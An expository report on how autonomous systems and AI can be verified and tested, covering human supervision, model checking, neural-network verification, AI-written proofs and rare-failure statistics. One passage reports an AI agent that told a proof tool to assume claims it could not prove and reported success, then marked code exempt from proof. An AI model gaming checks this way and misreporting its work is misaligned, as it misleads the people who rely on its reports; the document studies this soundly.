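The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) argues in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that pairing people with machines would not, by itself, prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons. It uses the term "autonomous weapons" for those that select and attack targets without further human intervention after launch.

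UNIDIR's argument starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, so that one failure spreads before anyone can respond. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled. Learned components would add to the problem because even their operators do not fully understand how these components reach decisions.

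UNIDIR argues that adding a human supervisor does not remove these properties and may make matters worse. A supervisor serves as a backup, and a backup is one more part that can interact with the others and can encourage people to take more risks. Automation also changes the human's work instead of simply reducing it. The supervisor must now predict what a complicated machine will do, often with little feedback, and people tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for contrary evidence. UNIDIR adds that commanders may have military reasons to weaken supervision, such as keeping radio silence to hide an attack from the enemy.

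The San Francisco power cut supports the point about backups, since a precaution caused the stoppages that Waymo described. The Patriot cases support the point about accepting a computer's answer.

Scharre accepts most of this analysis, including Perrow's theory, but concludes that teams of people and machines are better than either alone. He regards the human as a circuit breaker between one engagement and the next. Operators did not prevent the Patriot's mistakes in 2003, but they regained control after each, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing on friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. He also describes a later US system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells, in which software marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft and a person must still confirm every target. He says operators must be trained to take an active part, because otherwise the human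 is in the loop "in name only".

The two positions are compatible, because UNIDIR asks whether supervision prevents accidents, while Scharre's strongest evidence is that it stops one accident from becoming many. Both can be right about the Patriot, where people intervened too late to save three airmen but perhaps in time to save others. A human's value as a circuit breaker depends on how much time they have to act. Scharre notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, a human partner adds nothing to a computer and may introduce errors, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

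UNIDIR also objects to supervision on grounds of fairness. It argues that holding operators accountable for a weapon they cannot understand or control makes them "designated scapegoats" and does little to prevent the next accident. UNIDIR therefore wants policymakers to take responsibility for deciding which weapons are acceptable. One option it gives is a ban or moratorium under which anyone who wanted to introduce such a weapon would first have to show that it was safe, although UNIDIR considers this unlikely to happen.

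## Exhaustive checking and formal proof: what they can cover

Engineers can show that something is true of every state of a system by checking each state or by reasoning about many states together. Almost any autonomous system has too many states to check individually. Reasoning about many together can still work, and a short proof sometimes covers infinitely many states.

### How quickly states multiply

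Each yes-or-no variable added to a system doubles the number of possible states, so a system with *n* such variables has 2<sup>n</sup> states. Three hundred of them fit in 38 bytes of memory, about as much as a short sentence, but have about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at 10<sup>80</sup>. A computer that had checked a billion states every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> of them.

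A camera makes the numbers far larger. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 brightness values (224 × 224 × 3), each with 256 possible levels. The number of possible images is

256<sup>150,528</sup> ≈ 10<sup>362,507</sup>

That number would fill about 120 pages if printed at 3,000 digits a page. Most of these images look like static, and no camera will ever record them. But nobody can write a rule that separates the realistic images from the rest, so a tester can't list only the realistic ones.

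Sequences of decisions multiply the count again. A robot that picks one of ten actions every second has 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences of actions in a minute. If its surroundings can respond to each action in five ways, there are 50<sup>60</sup>, or about 10<sup>102</sup>, possible sequences of actions and responses.

An AI agent receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible eight-token messages and about 10<sup>470</sup> possible hundred-token messages. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that sees only a model's outputs may have to try every possible message, because the model could respond properly to all but one and its other responses would give no evidence of the exception.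 A verifier that can read the model's internal calculations may do better by looking for reasons why whole groups of messages lead to the same result.

### Model checking, and proofs that skip the list

Model checking is an automatic search through every state a model of a system can reach. Engineers write down the starting states, the steps the system can take and a property that must always hold. A program then follows every possible step from every state it finds, until it reaches a state that breaks the property or runs out of new states. If it finds such a state, it prints the steps that led there.

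Suppose the warehouse robot uses an automatic door. The robot can be approaching, in the doorway or clear of it. The door can be open, closing or shut, and its sensor either detects something or does not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. The door must never close on the robot, but the model checker finds a sequence in which it does. The door starts to close just before the robot comes into the sensor's view, and the robot drives in. Testers could miss this for months if the timing has to match to a tenth of a second. The model checker finds it because it tries every order of events that the model allows.

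Ten robots with ten doors have 18<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.6 trillion, combinations. Engineers call this growth state explosion. Symbolic methods reduce the work by using one formula to represent many states. The formula "door 1 is open" represents more than a trillion of those combinations, and the checker can work out what happens next to all of them in one calculation.

Abstraction reduces the work by leaving out detail. If the robots never share a door, engineers can check one robot with one door and apply the result to all ten. If an abstraction includes everything the real system can do, proving the abstraction safe also proves the real system safe. It may also allow behaviour that the real system cannot produce, which leads to false alarms.

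Some proofs cover infinitely many states. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at speed *v*, the wall is a distance *d* away, and the brakes slow the robot at a rate *a*. At the start the robot satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

The controller lets the robot keep driving only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad* will still hold at the end of the next control cycle, where *v* is the robot's speed, *a* is its braking deceleration and *d* is its distance to the wall. Otherwise, the robot brakes. Braking over a distance *s* reduces *v*² by 2*as*. It also reduces *d* by *s*, so 2*ad* falls by the same amount and the inequality still holds. Because *v*² cannot be negative, *d* cannot become negative either, so the robot never goes through the wall. This argument covers every possible speed and distance without testing them individually.

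Engineers call such a statement an invariant because it remains true at every step. How hard a proof is therefore depends less on the number of states than on whether they share a regularity that someone can find, as with a pocket calculator's multiplication procedure. Dahm's phrase "near-infinite state" describes an obstacle to testing, but a large state space alone does not make proof impossible.

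The braking proof assumes a value for *a*. On a wet floor the brakes may be weaker, and the robot may hit the wall even though the mathematics is correct. Leahy and colleagues explain that engineers often have to prove facts about a model because the real system is too complex. Such a proof applies to the real system only as far as the model preserves the characteristics that matter.

### What undecidability rules out

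In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on checking programs, now called Rice's theorem. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program has the property "this program never unlocks the fire exit". Take any program that has no access to the lock, and add a final instruction that unlocks the exit. The new program unlocks the exit exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

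The theorem rules out any single method that works for every program, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. So are checkers that sometimes give an inconclusive result, and languages that restrict programmers to code that is easier to analyse. A regulator can require developers to submit a proof with each design and reject any design that lacks one, so it does not need to be able to judge every possible design.

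*The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, blurs this distinction by citing Rice's theorem among the results that make "universal verification of general-purpose AI safety" impossible. That is right if "universal" means a single algorithm that judges every program, but the theorem does not rule out proving that a given AI system is safe. Strictly, the theorem also applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so an exhaustive search could in principle settle any question about its behaviour, but the number of states usually makes that search impractical.

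A similar limit applies to hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. The braking robot is one, because its speed changes smoothly while its controller switches between driving and braking. No algorithm can determine for every hybrid system whether it can ever reach a bad state, a problem called reachability. A continuous quantity can have unlimited decimal places, so a suitably designed hybrid system could use those digits to store unlimited data and imitate any computer program. An algorithm that solved reachability for all hybrid systems could therefore determine which programs finish, which no algorithm can do.

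Algorithms do exist for restricted classes, such as timed automata, whose only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate. For other hybrid systems, engineers can calculate a region that certainly contains every reachable state. If that region contains no bad state, the system is safe. Otherwise, they have to refine the calculation or look for an actual path to a bad state. An invariant can also settle a particular case, as it did for the robot and the wall.

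### Proving facts about a neural network

A neural network's behaviour comes from thousands or millions of learned numbers, so an engineer has no procedure to read. But the network is a mathematical function, which a verifier can analyse. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines the verifier's task as showing that no input in a chosen set leads to an output in an unsafe set.

The most common property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. For an input *x* and a maximum change ε, the verifier must prove:

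for every *x*′ in which each value differs from *x* by at most ε, the network gives *x*′ the same label as *x*

Engineers can check robustness without defining a stop sign in terms of pixels, because the check compares the network's answers for similar images. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can therefore still be robust, if it gives the same wrong answer for similar images.

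A simple way to prove robustness is to calculate the range of each value as it passes through the network. Consider an invented network that takes two sensor readings, 8 and 5, and brakes if its output *y* is above zero. It has two hidden neurons of a common type called ReLU, which output a sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

| Value | Range if each reading may change by 1 | Range if each reading may change by 3 |
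|---|---|---|
| First reading, *x*<sub>1</sub> | 7 to 9 | 5 to 11 |
| Second reading, *x*<sub>2</sub> | 4 to 6 | 2 to 8 |
| First neuron, *h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 11 to 15 | 7 to 19 |
| Second neuron, *h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) | 1 to 5 | 0 to 9 |
| Output, *y* = *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub> | 6 to 14 | −2 to 19 |

With changes of up to 1, the output stays above zero, so the network always brakes. This proves robustness for every pair of readings in the range, including fractional values. With changes of up to 3, the lower bound is −2 and the proof fails.

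The network is safe, because its true minimum is 4. The bound of −2 is too low because it combines the smallest *h*<sub>1</sub>, which needs *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 5, with the largest *h*<sub>2</sub>, which needs *x*<sub>1</sub> to be 11, and one reading cannot have both values. The verifier can reduce this error by splitting the range of *x*<sub>1</sub> into 5 to 8 and 8 to 11 and bounding each half separately. The lower bound is then 1 in both halves, which completes the proof.

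A verifier can also track how values depend on one another. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes the zonotope, a shape that extends a limited distance from a central point in several directions. If two neurons depend on the same reading, their shapes share a direction, and the verifier can cancel the shared part when it subtracts one from the other. In the example with changes of up to 1, this gives the exact output range, 8 to 12, instead of 6 to 14.

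Splitting can become very slow. A ReLU neuron that might be either positive or zero gives the verifier two cases, so *k* such neurons can give 2<sup>k</sup> cases. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. It also means that a verification method that was fast for every network could be used to solve thousands of hard problems in logic and scheduling quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

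A logical formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (C or D or not A)" can be translated into a neural network. Solving the formula means finding true or false values for the letters that make every bracket true. In the network, each letter becomes an input between 0 and 1. For each bracket, a neuron outputs 1 if everything in the bracket is false and 0 otherwise, and further neurons detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The network can then produce a particular output only if the formula has a solution, so any verifier that determines whether the network can produce that output also solves the formula.

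NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and particular cases may be easy. A yearly competition for neural-network verifiers includes 100 translated formulas of this kind, some with 100 variables and therefore about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations of true and false. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all 100 formulas within the time limit.

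### The 2026 verification competition

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on six groups of problems.

| Task | Parameters in the network | Input values | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
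|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Photographs, using the VGGNet16 network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

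VGGNet16 takes images made up of 150,528 values, and the number of possible images would take 120 pages to write out. The 18 properties to be checked cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Even if each value could move by only one brightness level up or down, a single photograph would have about 10<sup>71,820</sup> variants, and one proof could cover them all.

But the 18 proofs about VGGNet16 cover only images close to the chosen photographs. A new photograph needs a new proof, and an operator cannot know in advance which photographs a car's camera will take. The control-system certificates are much stronger because each proof covers every state within fixed bounds, but those networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The 94% figure comes from problems that verification researchers proposed and the competing teams voted on, so it is not the chance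 of success with an arbitrary network.

Robustness also reduces accuracy. For one group of problems, Kaulen trained image classifiers specifically to make robustness easier to prove. One of them labelled 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as robust to brightness changes of up to 2 levels in 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. An error rate above 40% would make a car's sign recognition useless, even with proofs of robustness.

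The verifiers are software and can be wrong. The organisers judged that one answer from the winner and 94 from another tool, NeuralSAT, were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas a computer running the network rounds at every step. A borderline case can therefore come out differently on different machines. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check.

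### Language models

Verification has made much less progress with language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, would predict the same next token after small changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. It needed a safety multiplier of 2 on its calculated bounds, because at 1.5 it had certified some cases that attacks then disproved. This margin was chosen by trial, so it can make a mistake less likely but does not prove that the prediction will stay the same.

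Even a sound proof of this kind would cover only one token, while an AI agent produces thousands of tokens and acts on them. A person can also rephrase a request in ways that change the numbers that represent it by far more than 0.002.

Agarwal and colleagues instead replace the language model with a simpler machine that existing methods can analyse. They prove that a particular kind of network with a running memory can reproduce the central calculation in a one-layer language model. They then approximate that network with a weighted automaton, which moves between a finite number of states and assigns a weight to each text. This conversion has the same problem of scale, because it fills a table with the results for every pair of short texts up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a limit of two tokens, there are about 2.5 billion texts and 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> pairs.

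### How AI has changed the cost of proof

For conventional software, the main obstacle to formal proof was long the amount of labour it required. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

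AI can now write much larger proofs in less time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

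Operating systems are more relevant to autonomous machines, because every other program on a computer depends on them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof for xv6, a small teaching version of the Unix operating system. The kernel, its central program, has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. The two researchers designed the overall approach and many of the intermediate steps, while AI agents wrote most of the detail. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

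The proof implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of several listed error messages. This holds for every order in which eight processor cores might carry out their steps, and it accounts for power cuts at any moment. No tester could try all those orders. The proof also starts from the bytes that the machine runs, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate it.

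Kaashoek and Zeldovich state the limits of the result. The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. They ran the real system to check that it responds. The theorem also does not address whether one program can spy on another, and it depends on a model of the processor. The project also found a bug in the official processor model, so the model needed checking too.

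The effort required has fallen similarly for security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote encryption and communications programs while a proof tool settled 49,280 claims about the code. For one encryption method, supervising the AI took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that the effort of supervision fell by a factor of 20 to 40, but warns that this is based on a single comparison. For most of the programs, the proofs show only that certain errors are absent, such as reading outside a block of memory, not that the program does what it is meant to do.

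Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* is a project to translate 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean and prove each translation correct. AI models did 97% of it without help. The company estimates that the proofs alone would have taken 2.5 person-years. Some verified code is also in everyday use. Slides from Lean (2026) describe programs, backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof, that add random noise to protect personal data in an Amazon service.

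### What a cheap proof leaves to people

In the textbook project, nobody had to decide what "correct" meant for each statement, because the answer was in the original text. The Riemann hypothesis was also a favourable case, because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning since 1859 and can state it in a few lines. Engineers have no such statement for "drive considerately", and writing proofs faster would not give them one.

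Even simple software can have a specification that leaves out something important. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes how an AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean. The agent proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that saves no space because it leaves the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy it. Engineers would need a further requirement, or a test, to exclude that program.

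AI agents do take advantage of such freedom. *Vero* (2026) tested them on 43 tasks in which they had to write code and prove that it met a specification. Some agents avoided algorithms that were hard to verify and wrote simpler ones that met the same specification. This is good engineering if the specification includes everything that matters, but it is a problem if the program also needs to be fast and the specification doesn't require it.

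Philipp gives two examples of correct proofs with wrong specifications. In a program for secure remote login, the AI swapped two fields in the recipe for a secret key. The proof tool accepted every claim, because none of them concerned the order of the fields. The fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independently written program for the same purpose. In the second example, a program encoded two bits at a time, as the smallest version of an encryption method requires, but the larger versions need a different number. The proof tool again found nothing wrong, and the mistake came to light only when the program was run on standard test data for the larger versions.

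De Moura argues that nobody can game a proof, because it covers every input. Philipp's experience suggests that an AI agent can still change what has to be proved. When one agent could not prove some claims, it told the proof tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking parts of the code as exempt from proof. Neither trick produced a false proof of the original claims, but a person still has to check which claims the finished proof covers and what it assumes.

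Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher set an AI agent to attack the verified zlib in April 2026. After 105 million attempts, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code. However, it found one in the Lean software that runs every Lean program, and it found that a small malicious file could crash the unverified code that opens archives.

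De Moura suggests writing the specification as a slow, simple program that people can easily see is right, then having AI prove that a fast version always gives the same answer. This suits compression and encryption. It would not help with a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write even a slow program that defines a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Leahy and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the requirement that a car stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The car has to perceive the pedestrian, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Engineers may be able to verify each step separately, but they describe perception in terms of sensor signals and braking in terms of forces, so a proof about the whole car has to connect those descriptions. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, identified the lack of clear, usable requirements as a major bottleneck,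 along with surroundings that are partly unknown and can change without warning. AI has since reduced the labour of proof far more than it has eased either of these problems.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to prove the safety of advanced AI systems as a whole. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers of sufficiently risky or capable systems should have to demonstrate that those systems are safe, to a standard at least as strict as the one for critical infrastructure. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the example of the robot and the wall, the world model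 is the braking formula, the specification is that the robot must not hit the wall, and the proof is the argument from the invariant.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would prefer researchers to study the threats directly. Andrew Dickson is extremely sceptical, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs will provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from the proposal's side, calls these the two most substantial written or recorded critiques.

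Martinez Suñe answers one common objection by pointing out that the specification can limit the probability of harm instead of requiring a failure rate of zero. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still depends on the world model. Suppose a proof shows that a car will cause serious harm on fewer than one trip in a million, using a model in which one trip in 10,000 involves a flooded road. If the car then operates during a week of storms when one trip in ten involves a flooded road, that figure no longer applies, even though the proof contains no error.

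People may be harder to model than roads. In the comments under that reply, a critic asks how anyone could build a sound model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. A sound model would have to include every way a person might react to a message. Because people sometimes react badly to harmless messages, such a model might rule out any AI that talks to people. A narrower model would allow more AIs, but it could leave out the weakness that a manipulative AI would find.

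Another participant in the discussion thinks much of the proposal is too undeveloped to help soon, but sees value in using AI to improve software security. The xv6 proof supports that view and shows why Hatfield-Dodds's objection is stronger in some fields than in others. For an operating system, the world model is mostly an industry body's processor specification, and even that contained an error. For a driverless car, it would have to include the floodwater, traffic cones and hidden police officer that Waymo's cars failed to handle correctly.

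## How much testing can show about rare failures

Proving that a car drives well requires an exact definition of good driving, so engineers also run the car and count its failures. This works for frequent failures, but the amount of testing needed grows in proportion to a failure's rarity and soon exceeds what anyone can carry out.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 3,000 deliveries and never blocks a fire exit. Let *p* be the chance that it blocks one on any given delivery. If the deliveries are independent, the chance of *n* clean deliveries in a row is

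(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For *p* = 1/1,000 and *n* = 3,000, this comes to about 5%. A robot that blocked exits more often than once in 1,000 deliveries would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record, so statisticians state with 95% confidence that *p* is at most 1 in 1,000. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the general rule:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

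After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The true rate may be far lower, since a perfect robot would have the same record. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

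Butler and Finelli (1993) reached a similar result at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

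Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the software, the chance of *t* more hours without failure after *t*<sub>0</sub> clean hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub> ÷ (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. After any failure-free period, there is only a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will be failure-free too.

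### Why repairs and duplicate software do not close the gap

Testing also improves software, because engineers repair the faults it exposes. Littlewood and Strigini use records from a command and control system to show how these gains shrink. After its 40th failure, the system had run for 6,380 units of time, and its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run nearly twelve times as long, for 74,364 units, but the estimated average had risen less than fourfold, to 1,054.

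The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so those that remain tend to cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the original.

Butler and Finelli generously assumed that each repair to one experimental program would keep cutting its failure rate by the same proportion. The program would then reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding just the last bug would take about 340,000 years.

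Engineers have also tried having separate teams write two versions of the same software. As with backup sensors, the two would almost never fail together if their failures were independent. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, two versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than independence would imply. An input that is difficult for one team's program is often difficult for the other's. To measure how often both fail together, testers would have to run the pair for as long as they would a single system.

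### Test mileage for driverless cars

Driverless cars face an easier standard, because human drivers cause far more than one death per billion hours of driving. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated for the research organisation RAND how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers in the US in 2013.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
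|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 275 million miles comes from the same 3/*n* rule. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Google's test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test driving them before release.

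These estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because companies released the cars anyway and the fleets grew. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company. They had passed 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026).

The total is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the table, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because the table's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance, so a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison and publishes no separate rate for fatal crashes.

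In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman called the company's statements that it was already saving lives "hype". He estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a single death to show that it matched the average human driver. He assumed that the fleet would keep driving at its rate at the time, which has since risen considerably.

The remaining distance depends heavily on how safe the cars are. Detecting a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, or more than 50 years at about 50 million miles a quarter. Two or fewer deaths in 580 million miles would be enough to show that the cars' death rate is lower than the human one, and if the true rate were 80% lower, the fleet would have about an 87% chance of achieving that. Waymo could reach 580 million miles within two years. The national death rate used for comparison includes rural roads and freeways, so a proper comparison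 would need a rate for the city streets where most of the driving took place.

### Which crashes are common enough to count

Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare. The table gives approximate crash counts, calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo's cars | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
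|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 440 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Death | No separate figure | 3, at the 2013 national rate | Too few miles to tell |

Chance alone cannot explain the gap, even though three serious crashes is a small number. The usual 95% range for a count of three goes up to about nine, which is less than a sixth of 58. The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's figures for Atlanta show a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time.

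The size of the advantage also depends on how researchers estimate the human crash rate. Waymo assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Outside researchers' estimates of Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers vary. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 68% fewer crashes of the sort that people typically report to the police. Waymo has to report even trivial contact, so the IIHS researchers read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims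 over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of newer cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

Crashes and insurance claims measure different things, so the percentages need not agree. Together they are good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers where they operate. Similar evidence is not available for every company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that such studies need the operator's mileage, which only some publish.

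Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few miles on freeways. None of the cities in it gets much snow. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed lane without hitting anything.

### What a software update does to the count

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software. The company says that dividing them by version would leave too few miles for a comparison, and that researchers often combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but the combined data are weaker evidence about the next version.

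A strict tester might restart the mile count with every update. Suppose a version stays in use for six weeks while the fleet drives four million miles a week. Even with no deaths, those 24 million miles would show only that the death rate is below 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate. If updates kept coming at that pace, the tester would never collect enough miles on one version to show that the rate is any lower.

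Ignoring software updates when counting test miles is also a mistake. The school-bus fault first appeared in the August 2025 release, so driving with earlier software could not have revealed it. Earlier miles are still partly useful if engineers can show that an update changed only a limited part of the car's behaviour. Whether it did is a central question when an authority decides whether to recertify a system. Waymo checks each new version separately before release rather than relying on the combined record of all versions.

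### When the 3/*n* rule fails

The rule also assumes that every trial is independent, that the trials represent future use and that testers recognise each failure.

Trials are not independent when they repeat one another. Suppose the robot's 3,000 deliveries consist of 30 routes driven 100 times each, and whether it blocks an exit depends only on the route. The record then contains 30 independent trials instead of 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is one in ten instead of one in 1,000. Similarly, when seven Waymo cars drove into the same closed lane on one day, the seven failures revealed little more about the software than one would have.

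Trials are representative if each kind of situation is as common in testing as it will be in use. This is hard because there are many kinds of rare situation, and even a large sample will miss most of them. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can be stated only for a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

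To recognise failures, testers need an oracle, which is a person or program that judges whether each result is correct. If the oracle detects only a share *d* of the failures, the upper limit rises to

3 ÷ (*nd*)

If the oracle, the check that decides whether each test passed, misses half the failures, the upper limit that a clean record places on the failure rate doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, a clean record sets no limit on how often that kind occurs. Crashes are easy to recognise, but an AI agent's report may contain a plausible invented figure, and checking that figure may take longer than producing it.

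### Whether testers can generalise from a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs testers can observe, but not its internal workings. Wojton and Porter, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued in 2020 that testers cannot generalise from tests of such a system. In their road-edge example, more tests with the same edges would not have shown whether the vehicle was responding to contrast or to height.

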